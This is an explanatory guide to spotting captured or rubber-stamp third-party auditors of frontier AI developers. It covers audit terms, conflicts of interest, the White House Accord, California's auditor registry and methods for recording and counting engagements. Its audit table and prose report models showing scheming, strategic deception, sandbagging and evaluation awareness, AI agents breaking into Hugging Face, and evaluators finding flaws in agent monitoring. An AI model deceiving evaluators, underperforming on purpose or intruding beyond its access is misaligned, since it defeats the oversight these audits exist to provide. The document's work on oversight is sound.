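# Detecting captured or repeat third-party auditors of frontier AI systems

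## What captured and repeat auditors are, and how frontier AI is audited today

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They publish claims about safety and security, e.g. that a model refuses certain requests or that outsiders cannot steal it. Most readers cannot check these claims because much of the evidence is confidential and takes specialist knowledge to interpret. A third-party auditor is an outside body that examines some of this evidence and reports on it. The developer usually chooses the auditor, agrees the terms of the work and decides what the auditor may see, which makes it hard for everyone else to tell whether an audit was a real check or a formality.

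A captured auditor's findings are biased towards the developer's interest because of money, access, personal ties or the hope of future work. A rubber stamp is an approval given with little or no independent checking. An engagement is one piece of audit work by one auditor for one developer, and a repeat auditor is one that appears in many engagements.

### Audits, evaluations, certificates and embedded teams

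The field has no settled vocabulary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with 48 authors, uses "evaluation" for any work that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming whether one specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, done to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For frontier AI, it also requires the auditor to have deep and secure access to non-public information.

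Suppose a developer claims that "this model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon". An evaluator would ask the model test questions about obtaining, growing and spreading a pathogen, and report the scores. These scores measure one version of the model under one set of conditions. Someone must still judge whether a given score amounts to "serious help", and a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

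An auditor would start from the sentence and ask who decided what counts as serious help, and on what evidence. The auditor would also check whether customers get the same version that the evaluators tested, whether the filter for dangerous questions covers every product through which people reach the model, and whether an employee or a thief could run the model without the filter. This requires test logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff, as well as access to the model.

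Certification is a statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a recent offering that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's data controls, with a certificate for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. (Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has a stake in this.) For the biological weapon claim, a certifier might confirm that the developer has a written procedure for biological testing and followed it. That certificate could be correct even if the claim is false, because the standard may not require the test that would have shown this.

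Embedded evaluation gives an outside team continuing, employee-like access inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. Outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. But some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using a model internally, and many depend as much on the procedures around the model as on the model itself. An embedded team could examine earlier versions of the model in our example, ask engineers which biological tests they ran and then dropped, and find out whether staff use a version with the filter switched off. Apollo is itself taking on this kind of work. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day after the first paper, concedes that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if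 nobody acts on their findings.

"Embedded" describes where a team sits and for how long, but not what it is there to do. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. For one of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra help but thought it looked a lot like contract work.

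The term "third party" is similarly loose. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) give the conventional scheme: a company conducts a first-party audit of its own products, a contractual counterparty conducts or commissions a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. They note that some people would call a consultant hired by the company a third party, while others would say the work isn't "external" oversight because the company pays for it. Much of today's frontier AI auditing falls into this disputed category.

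According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and developers that grant more access do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Readers often learn the results from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much the auditor has to take on trust, and place the best current practice at the lowest level. An auditor could rule out material deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a diligent auditor therefore currently has to take the developer's word for something. This doesn't prove that the audit is a rubber stamp, but hiding it makes the audit report worse.

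### Frequency, conflict and the absence of checking

An auditor may appear often, have a conflict of interest, or fail to check. Any of these can occur without the others, though critics tend to conflate them.

A nonprofit that takes no fees from developers, tests a dozen models a year for five companies and publishes several failures would be a repeat auditor but not a captured one. The closest real example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR also documented the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and took on an investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. METR's frequent involvement doesn't show whether its work is good or bad.

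An auditor can also have a conflict of interest without being a repeat auditor. For example, a consultancy with a large sales partnership with a developer might still do a sound check on its first AI audit, recomputing the developer's results from the raw data and reporting that a safeguard fails. Accenture has a similar conflict. Anthropic pays it to act as an embedded evaluator, and Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. That justifies closer scrutiny of Accenture's work, but not yet a verdict on it.

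Reviews can also fail when the company did not choose the reviewer. Raji and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration, a regulator, has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when assessing medical devices that use AI. They also report that the US government's standards institute tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and so overlooked very large gaps in error rates until outside researchers intervened. Having too few reviewers can have the same effect. Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access, and in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the volume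 of documents. This is a vendor's opinion, not a finding, but the small number of reviewers makes it plausible.

### Routes to capture

Payment is the most obvious route to capture. The developer selects and pays the auditor, then decides whether to rehire it the next year. An auditor with few possible clients knows it may lose one if it publishes an adverse finding, meaning a conclusion that a claim is false, a safeguard is inadequate or the evidence is insufficient. That pressure exists even if nobody asks for a softer report. If developers rehire lenient firms and drop strict ones, the market also becomes more lenient, even if no individual auditor changes its practices. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Raji and colleagues note that being selected, paid or employed by the audited company has compromised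 auditors of companies' environmental and social records.

A nonprofit that refuses fees avoids this pressure but still needs the developer's cooperation. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, describes three levels of outside assessment at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level need the company's permission to publish, while those at the middle level learn more and can publish without it. Only METR has the highest level. An evaluator who wants to move up, or fears moving down, has some reason to please Anthropic.

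Access also depends on staff who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken rules on sensitive company information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. When staff stay silent out of fear, evaluators lose information even if nobody refuses their requests.

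An auditor that also consults for a developer may end up judging its own work. Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews controls it helped design. If the auditor does other business with the developer, even business unrelated to safety, a harsh report puts that revenue at risk along with the audit fee. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

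The remaining routes to capture are personal ties and ambitions. An evaluator may have friends at the developer, may have worked there, or may hope to. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, because expecting a job offer or reviewing former teammates puts pressure on an auditor that payment records would not show. A whole organisation can also hope to join the developer through an acquisition. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is arguably evidence of Goodfire's independence, but the report also shows that an auditor may stand to gain far more from a developer than a modest contract suggests.

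### Why the same names recur

Few people can audit frontier AI systems. The CNBC article describes "a handful of small third-party groups", mostly nonprofits. Tom's Guide repeats a figure from the documentary *The AI Doc* of fewer than 200 people working on AI safety, against more than 20,000 building general AI. The figure is not an exact count, but the disproportion is plausible. Eligibility requirements narrow the pool further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for expertise in what frontier models can do and how tests of them go wrong, and it excludes anyone who holds equity in the company under evaluation.

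If six developers each need one auditor and only four groups qualify, at least one group must serve two or more developers. The overlap grows quickly if each developer wants several auditors, as OpenAI did. *Frontier AI Auditing* also reflects how small the field is. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors, so some of the people proposing standards for auditors work for organisations that the standards would govern.

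Repetition also has benefits, because auditors who have seen several developers from the inside can compare them, recognise weak safeguards they have seen before and pass on good ones. A rule that penalised auditors for appearing often would therefore remove the most experienced ones first.

### The White House Accord

Until the autumn of 2026 outside auditing in the United States rested mainly on individual arrangements between developers and evaluators, with some state law beginning to bear on it. On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document in which the companies commit themselves to four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of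 the wording. Each company agrees to:

1. run internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems;
3. work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended";
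4. designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports of the internal and external auditors and see that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but a commentator in the National Law Review observed that it creates no legal duty, penalty, supervising agency or government certificate. The same commentator noted that the text does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what independence requires, how auditors should test and report, or whether anyone must publish the results. According to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised to. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

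The phrase "auditor or evaluator" in the third layer means that a company could satisfy it with model tests alone. Checking whether controls operate as intended is also narrower than checking whether they suffice. In the biological weapon example, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the filter blocks what its designers meant it to block, without checking whether a determined user could get the same help by other means.

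A White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day window that runs to about mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study from the President's science advisers that covers, among other topics, "model control and accountability". Task force officials met the companies on 3 December, and The Jerusalem Post reported the deadlines they agreed in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards in place for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

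The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due, so early audits may have little to measure a company against except its own intentions. The accord itself contains the word "independent", but the passage Reuters quoted from the White House statement says only that the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The omission may just be shorthand. Six companies face the same deadline and only a handful of groups are qualified, so there will be many repeat auditors, and perhaps some newcomers whose competence nobody has tested.

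### Two ways to be wrong

An investigator looking for rubber-stamp auditors can miss one or wrongly accuse a sound auditor. Missing one leaves customers, insurers and boards relying on audits that provide no real assurance, and if it is a repeat auditor, the damage extends to every system it approved. A false accusation can cause a small nonprofit to lose its funding and access, and few other auditors could replace it. It can also benefit a developer that wants a strict auditor discredited. A lower threshold for suspicion catches more rubber-stamp auditors but also harms more sound ones, so investigators need several kinds of evidence before naming anyone.

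The investigator first compiles a record of who audited what. They then use overlap analysis, matching records from separate sources to see which auditors, funders, people or incidents recur together, and compare different auditors' verdicts. Next they check the audit reports for signs of copied or missing work, and then examine the auditor's conflicts of interest. Testing the auditor gives more direct evidence. One test is a back-check, an independent repetition of part of an audit, and another is a planted flaw, a known defect that a competent check should find. Confidentiality weakens each of these methods to a different degree, so the investigator has to work out what remains detectable before weighing the evidence, choosing a response and stating how far the methods can support it.

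## Recording who audited what

An investigator cannot tell whether an auditor approves unusually often without knowing how many engagements it has had. The investigator has to build that record from system cards, auditors' own lists, company announcements and press reports, with one row per engagement. Each row lists the auditor, subcontractor, developer, model version, dates, scope, access, payer, verdict and source.

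### Filling in a row

An entry in an auditor's list of evaluations does not always make exactly one row. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes a list of its model evaluations, each with a date and a tag, either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". One entry from January 2025 covers Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so it makes two rows. The entries on DeepSeek and Qwen models make none, because METR tested those models after their release without the developers' involvement. They belong on a separate sheet as a comparison, because no developer could limit what METR saw or published.

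The record should give the model version the auditor tested, which may differ from the one customers received. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the company's tests for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend. Apollo tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and a near-final checkpoint (a saved state from late in training) of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Results from an early snapshot may make the released model look better or worse than it is.

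Each row needs separate dates for the work and its publication. METR dates its report on GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June 2026 and Apollo dates its entry to 9 July, but those dates don't show which tested the model first. Publication can come more than two months after the work ends. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes work that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did from 21 July to 11 August 2026 and made public on 22 October. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during those weeks, but the evaluators assessed it as it stood on and before 21 July. Joint work like this gets two rows, one per auditor, with a shared engagement number so that nobody mistakes them for two independent checks.

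Access can vary between engagements, even for the same auditor. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR had employee-like access. Five days later METR published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers had started under older terms, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication. Because the dates are so close, a reader could easily assume that the review relied on the new access. METR's access differed again in its other reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for the October 2025 review, and the unredacted original report for the March 2026 review (METR, 2026).

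The scope field should also cover how the auditor did the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site for METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report admitted that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. An AI agent is not a subcontractor, but someone who sees only "METR" in the row would probably assume that people read the logs.

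Verdicts rarely reduce to pass or fail. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which a pass-or-fail record would have to misreport or omit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but said it was plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because METR supported one claim and doubted another, the row needs a verdict for each. A workable set of codes is "supports", "adverse", "mixed", "declined" and "measurement only", with the auditor's own words alongside so that others can check the coding.

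The auditor may also revise its report. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences. An investigator who keeps only the latest version could lose an objection that the developer has since answered, and such objections are some of the best evidence that an auditor checks the developer's work.

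### Auditors with more than one name

Searching for an auditor only under its current name misses work it did under earlier names. In its reply to a survey by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and "Pattern Labs" as outside testers and cited its o3 system card. Pattern Labs is now called Irregular. Counting the two names as separate firms would make a repeat auditor look like two occasional ones. The same reply mentions the "US and UK AI Safety Institutes", but by September 2025 OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) used their new names, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute.

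Faculty and Accenture raise a different problem because Faculty is part of Accenture but keeps its own name. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces a partnership with Accenture that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead. Press reports of this single engagement sometimes name Accenture and sometimes Faculty.

Each record should keep the auditor's name exactly as the source prints it, and add a permanent identifier for the organisation, its parent company, and the date the ownership began. The date matters because a parent's commercial ties to a developer don't taint work the subsidiary did before the parent bought it.

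### "None" and "not disclosed"

A blank cell can mean that the answer is none, that nobody has disclosed it, or that the investigator hasn't looked yet, so each case needs its own code. "None" requires an explicit statement by someone in a position to know. "Not disclosed" requires a search of both the auditor's and the developer's documents that turned up no answer. Any other blank is coded "unchecked".

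METR's work includes an example of each answer on redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions to their review, so the code is "none". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the code is "yes", with the extent noted. In the pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood had no right to disclose redactions independently, so the code is "not disclosed" unless OpenAI discloses them.

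If the investigator fills every blank with "none", the least open auditors and developers will appear to have the fewest problems. The pilot at OpenAI will look as free of redactions as the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and the assessment in which METR described Anthropic's redactions will look the worst of the three.

METR states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, so the payment entry in its rows is "no fee; access and tokens". Apollo's list has no information about fees, so its payment entries stay "unchecked" until someone searches further.

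### The announcements of autumn 2026

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic named METR, Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio as evaluators. It was also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Because talks are not an engagement, the record lists Hugging Face in a note rather than a row.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives more detail on the terms. METR's team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. SecureBio has the much narrower task of reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, at the lowest of the company's three access levels. The work with Accenture covers testing models and their safeguards, deliberate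 attempts to make models misbehave, and assessments of whether they behave as intended. Anthropic described the partnerships other than METR's as early-stage. A company summary would list all three as "independent evaluators", but their scope and access differ so much that counting them as equals would be misleading.

A month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four assessors. Mowshowitz reproduces the terms for three of them:

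- Apollo Research is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
- Goodfire is to analyse the internal workings of models during training, to help monitor, debug and align them.
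- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which the model learns from rewards. The two have also agreed, so far only preliminarily, on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names the fourth firm, Transluce, which is to examine the alignment tests OpenAI runs in the later stages of training and look for what they miss.

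These descriptions come from the parties themselves, and other sources report limits on the access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, and Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation.

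Given such disputes, the access field should separately record what the auditor asked for, what it received, and what the developer withheld. METR published its proposal before the OpenAI agreement, so in this case an outsider can compare what METR asked for with what it received.

### A record for 2025 and 2026

The table below applies these rules to engagements from 2025 and 2026. A dash means the source in the last column doesn't give the fact, so most dashes stand for "unchecked" rather than "not disclosed". Joint work and METR's four-company exercise each take one row here but would take several in the full record. The exercise comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

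To save space, the table leaves out nine rows for METR's tests of individual models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7, o3 with o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It also leaves out two columns. The subcontractor column would be all dashes, and the payer column would read "no fee" for METR, "Anthropic" for Accenture and a dash almost everywhere else. "Evaluation awareness" is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and "sandbagging" is deliberate underperformance.

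| Date | Auditor | Developer | Subject and scope | Access | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Feb 2025 | Apollo Research | OpenAI | GPT-4.5: scheming | — | Lower risk than o1 | Apollo Research |
| 16 Apr 2025 | Apollo Research | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini: scheming, sabotage | Early and launch-candidate versions of o3 | Less scheming than o1; some deception remains | Apollo Research; Future of Life Institute |
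| 2025 | Pattern Labs (Irregular) | OpenAI | o3 | Early and launch-candidate versions | — | Future of Life Institute |
| 22 May 2025 | Apollo Research | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: deception, sabotage | Early snapshot of Opus 4 | More strategic deception than any frontier model Apollo had studied | Apollo Research |
| July 2025 | CAISI | OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent: security | Early access, then released product | Two new vulnerabilities | OpenAI |
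| 7 Aug 2025 | Apollo Research | OpenAI | GPT-5: covert and deceptive actions | — | Deceptive in some scenarios | Apollo Research |
| 29 Sept 2025 | Apollo Research | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: deception, sandbagging | Snapshot | Evidence of sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness | Apollo Research |
| 28 Oct 2025 | METR | Anthropic | Pilot sabotage risk report | Internal documents, written answers, interviews | — | METR |
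| 18 Nov 2025 | Apollo Research | OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: scheming, sabotage | — | Likely incapable of catastrophic harm through scheming | Apollo Research |
| 11 Dec 2025 | Apollo Research | OpenAI | GPT-5.2: scheming, sabotage | — | Unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming | Apollo Research |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo Research | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex: scheming, sabotage | Near-final checkpoint | Stronger sabotage capabilities than earlier models | Apollo Research |
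| 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo Research | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: alignment risks | Checkpoint | Declined to assess | Apollo Research |
| 5 Mar 2026 | Apollo Research | OpenAI | GPT-5.4: scheming, sabotage | Near-final checkpoint | Low rates of deception, sandbagging and sabotage | Apollo Research |
| 12 Mar 2026 | METR | Anthropic | Sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report | — | METR |
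| 23 Apr 2026 | Apollo Research | OpenAI | GPT-5.5: scheming, sabotage | Final checkpoint | No evidence of substantially higher risk than comparison models | Apollo Research |
| 8 May 2026 | METR | Anthropic | February risk report: automated research | — | — (two versions) | METR |
| 19 May 2026 | METR | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Company-wide risk assessment | Most capable internal models, non-public information | — | METR |
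| 26 May 2026 | Apollo Research | Meta | Muse Spark: sabotage, covert actions | — | Highest evaluation awareness Apollo had observed | Apollo Research |
| 9 July 2026 | Apollo Research | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: scheming, sabotage | — | No evidence of substantially higher risk than comparison models | Apollo Research |
| 21 July–11 Aug 2026 | METR, Redwood Research | OpenAI | Monitoring of internal agents | Code, documents, some staff | Adverse: several new vulnerabilities | CNA |
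| 26 Aug 2026 | METR, with a researcher from another nonprofit | OpenAI | Hugging Face incident | Six days on site | — | Mother Jones |
| 20 Oct 2026 | METR | Anthropic | August risk report: misalignment | Internal report only | — | Jurkovic and colleagues |
| 5 Nov 2026 | METR | Anthropic | Speed-up of research by AI | High; most key evidence redacted | — | METR |
| 5 Nov 2026 | METR | Anthropic | August risk report: automated research | Private report, other non-public data | Mixed: low risk, but threshold plausibly crossed | METR |
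| Announced 18 Sept 2026 | Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Models, alignment, safeguards | Limited at first | Pending | Anthropic; NDTV |
| Under way Oct 2026 | SecureBio | Anthropic | August risk report: chemical and biological weapons | Lowest of three levels | Pending | NDTV |
| Announced 16 Nov 2026 | Apollo Research | OpenAI | Covert subversion | Selected models, training data and staff | Pending | Mowshowitz |
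| Announced 16 Nov 2026 | Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | "Deep access", undefined | Pending | Mother Jones; ITPro |
| Announced 16 Nov 2026 | METR | OpenAI | Misalignment in largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records from that run | Pending | Mowshowitz |
| Announced 16 Nov 2026 | Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Pre-approved models, documents and staff | Pending | ITPro; Mother Jones |

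The table overrepresents auditors that publish good lists of their own work. Apollo accounts for 14 of the 30 lines partly because its list gives a date, scope and finding for every entry. An auditor with as many clients but no public list would hardly appear.

Apollo also wrote the one-line findings itself. The finding "No evidence of substantially higher risk than comparison models" compares one model with others and doesn't mean that any of them is safe, so the investigator should read the full report before coding the finding as "supports".

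### Evaluators without names

Some engagements are documented in too little detail to fill a complete row. OpenAI listed risk areas covered by the outside testing of GPT-5, including long-running autonomous work, deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity. The METR and Apollo entries for GPT-5 plausibly account for autonomy and deception. That leaves at least two more rows to find, for laboratory planning and cybersecurity, and the investigator can start with the model's system card.

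Auditors' lists have gaps too. METR's *Featured Research* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies with which METR has piloted risk assessments, but none of the dated entries below that statement names an Amazon model. METR also acknowledges access and tokens from xAI without listing a report on an xAI model. The access may have gone into general research or a pilot that never led to a public report, so neither gap implies that METR is hiding a bad result. The record should still include both relationships, with the missing fields marked.

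Critics have faulted Google DeepMind for reporting outside tests without naming the testers. This is no longer true of all its outside testing, because METR names the company as a partner and Google took part in the Frontier Risk Report. But this information comes from the auditor and covers the company as a whole rather than a named Gemini model, so readers can't use it to identify the testers behind a particular model card.

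An unnamed evaluator should still get a row, such as "unnamed A, Google, model X". Leaving it out would make the known auditors' share of the market look larger than it is. The investigator shouldn't assume that the unnamed testers of two models are the same firm, or that they are different firms. The easiest way to identify them is to ask the known auditors whether they did the work, and to record a refusal to answer as "not disclosed".

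### What the law makes visible

On 9 September 2026, California enacted a law that will create a public list of AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set up an AI Auditor Registry on its website by 1 January 2029. From that date, no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Each registered auditor pays an annual fee and receives a number, which it must display in its advertising. The number will help identify renamed firms if it stays with the firm when the name changes.

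The registry will be less useful for finding out who audited whom. The digest describes what auditors must submit only as "specified information" and mentions neither clients nor verdicts. An earlier version of the bill was more specific, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explains. The published fields were to be:

- the auditor's identity and contact details;
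- the types of AI system it audits;
- its certifications and who issued them;
- a description of the auditor and its services in at most 200 words;
- its standard operating procedure, in enough detail for a third party to judge whether its audits follow accepted practice.

This list didn't include the firms' clients or verdicts either. An investigator could have used it to learn that a firm exists and how it claims to work, but not that the firm had approved twenty systems in a row.

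The audit report goes to the audited company, and nothing in the digest requires anyone to publish it. The 2025 version required the report to include the audit's scope and objectives, the results and supporting documentation, steps towards meeting industry standards and state law, and a signed and dated statement that the auditor had completed the audit. The enacted law still requires a signed and dated statement, but it must now say that the audit followed the law's provisions. A regulator who obtains these reports could build a far better record than a journalist who has only the website.

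The bill's independence rules changed before enactment. In 2025 it barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed it in the 12 months before. According to its digest, the enacted law instead bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they take part in the audit. As described, this would let an auditor start job talks with the company days after signing the report. The law also forbids an audit where a financial, business, employment or other relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" the auditor's independence. This is broader than a ban on shareholdings, but someone has to judge what is reasonable.

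Licensed accountants and accounting firms that meet certain conditions are exempt from some independence standards and some duties to report information to the agency. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, it must notify the state's accountancy board, which investigates and reports back. The registry may therefore have less detailed entries for accounting firms than for small specialist auditors, so the investigator should also check the board's records.

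Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor through the website. The agency may investigate alleged violations, and a violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. The law also protects an auditor's employees from retaliation for specified kinds of whistleblowing. A removal would be valuable evidence, but readers can infer little from the absence of one, especially in the registry's first years.

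The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the 2025 bill, arguing that AI auditing lacked comprehensive audit standards, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct, and sufficient resources. If so, buyers may take a state registration number as a sign of quality when it shows only that the firm filed its details and paid a fee. Supporters of the bill replied that registration would help standard practices to develop. The 2025 version did require auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices", but that requirement has little effect until the industry agrees on such practices. The objection is a good reason not to treat registration as evidence of competence, but a weaker argument against having a registry, since even a bare list of auditors is more than investigators have now.

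The 2025 version counted an audit as "covered" only if another state statute required an independent third party to carry it out, and the committee noted that no such requirement existed at the time. The registry would therefore have excluded an audit that a developer commissioned to meet the voluntary White House Accord.

SB 813, another California bill, would leave audits voluntary, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's description in July 2025, when the bill was still before the Senate. A developer could seek certification from a private "multistakeholder regulatory organization" chosen by the Attorney General. In return, courts would presume that the developer was not liable for harm caused by the certified model, unless the other side proved otherwise. A record of such certificates would need an extra field for the body that authorised the certifier. Certification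 would also be worth far more to the developer than passing an ordinary audit, which increases the incentive to find a lenient certifier.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. They may skip outside testing if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search and cannot find a qualified evaluator. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, along with any available reports from the outside evaluators. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An official at the AI Office may therefore be able to record a model's auditor and verdict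 where a journalist must write "not disclosed".

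## Counting overlaps and comparing verdicts

An investigator who has a record of engagements can match it against other records and check whether an auditor finds fault less often than others who do similar work. Both methods produce leads rather than proof, because most suspicious patterns also have innocent explanations.

### Linking, counting and matching

Overlap analysis has four steps:

1. Link each auditor to every developer it has worked for, using permanent identifiers.
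2. Count the engagements for each auditor, and for each pair of auditor and developer.
3. Measure how concentrated the work is among a few auditors.
4. Match the list against a second source that someone else compiled, such as incident reports, enforcement decisions or later corrections.

Matching auditors by name alone will make the overlap count unreliable. The Financial Times found that Ben Borgers, a Colorado accountant, appeared under 14 names, including "Ben F orgers", on the forms that tell the US audit regulator who worked on each audit. In *Missing Form APs?*, Gow (2024) compared those forms with the auditors that companies name in their annual reports. He matched them on filing numbers and the end dates of accounting periods, so a misspelt name could not prevent a match. Filings that appear in only one source are also leads, though Gow acknowledges that they may have an innocent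 explanation.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each auditor's share of the engagements. It equals 1 if one auditor does everything and 0.25 if four auditors do a quarter each. Excluding the nine METR model tests, the table of 2025 and 2026 engagements has 39 lines if each joint job counts once. METR has 19 of them, Apollo Research has 14 and six other auditors have one each. The index is about 0.37, which is more concentrated than a market split equally among three auditors. This covers only disclosed work, and METR and Apollo disclose more than most auditors.

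Counting pairs, by contrast, shows that OpenAI accounts for 10 of Apollo's 14 lines, so Apollo would lose most of its recorded work if OpenAI stopped cooperating. This is a reason to examine the terms between them, but it isn't evidence that Apollo's findings are lenient.
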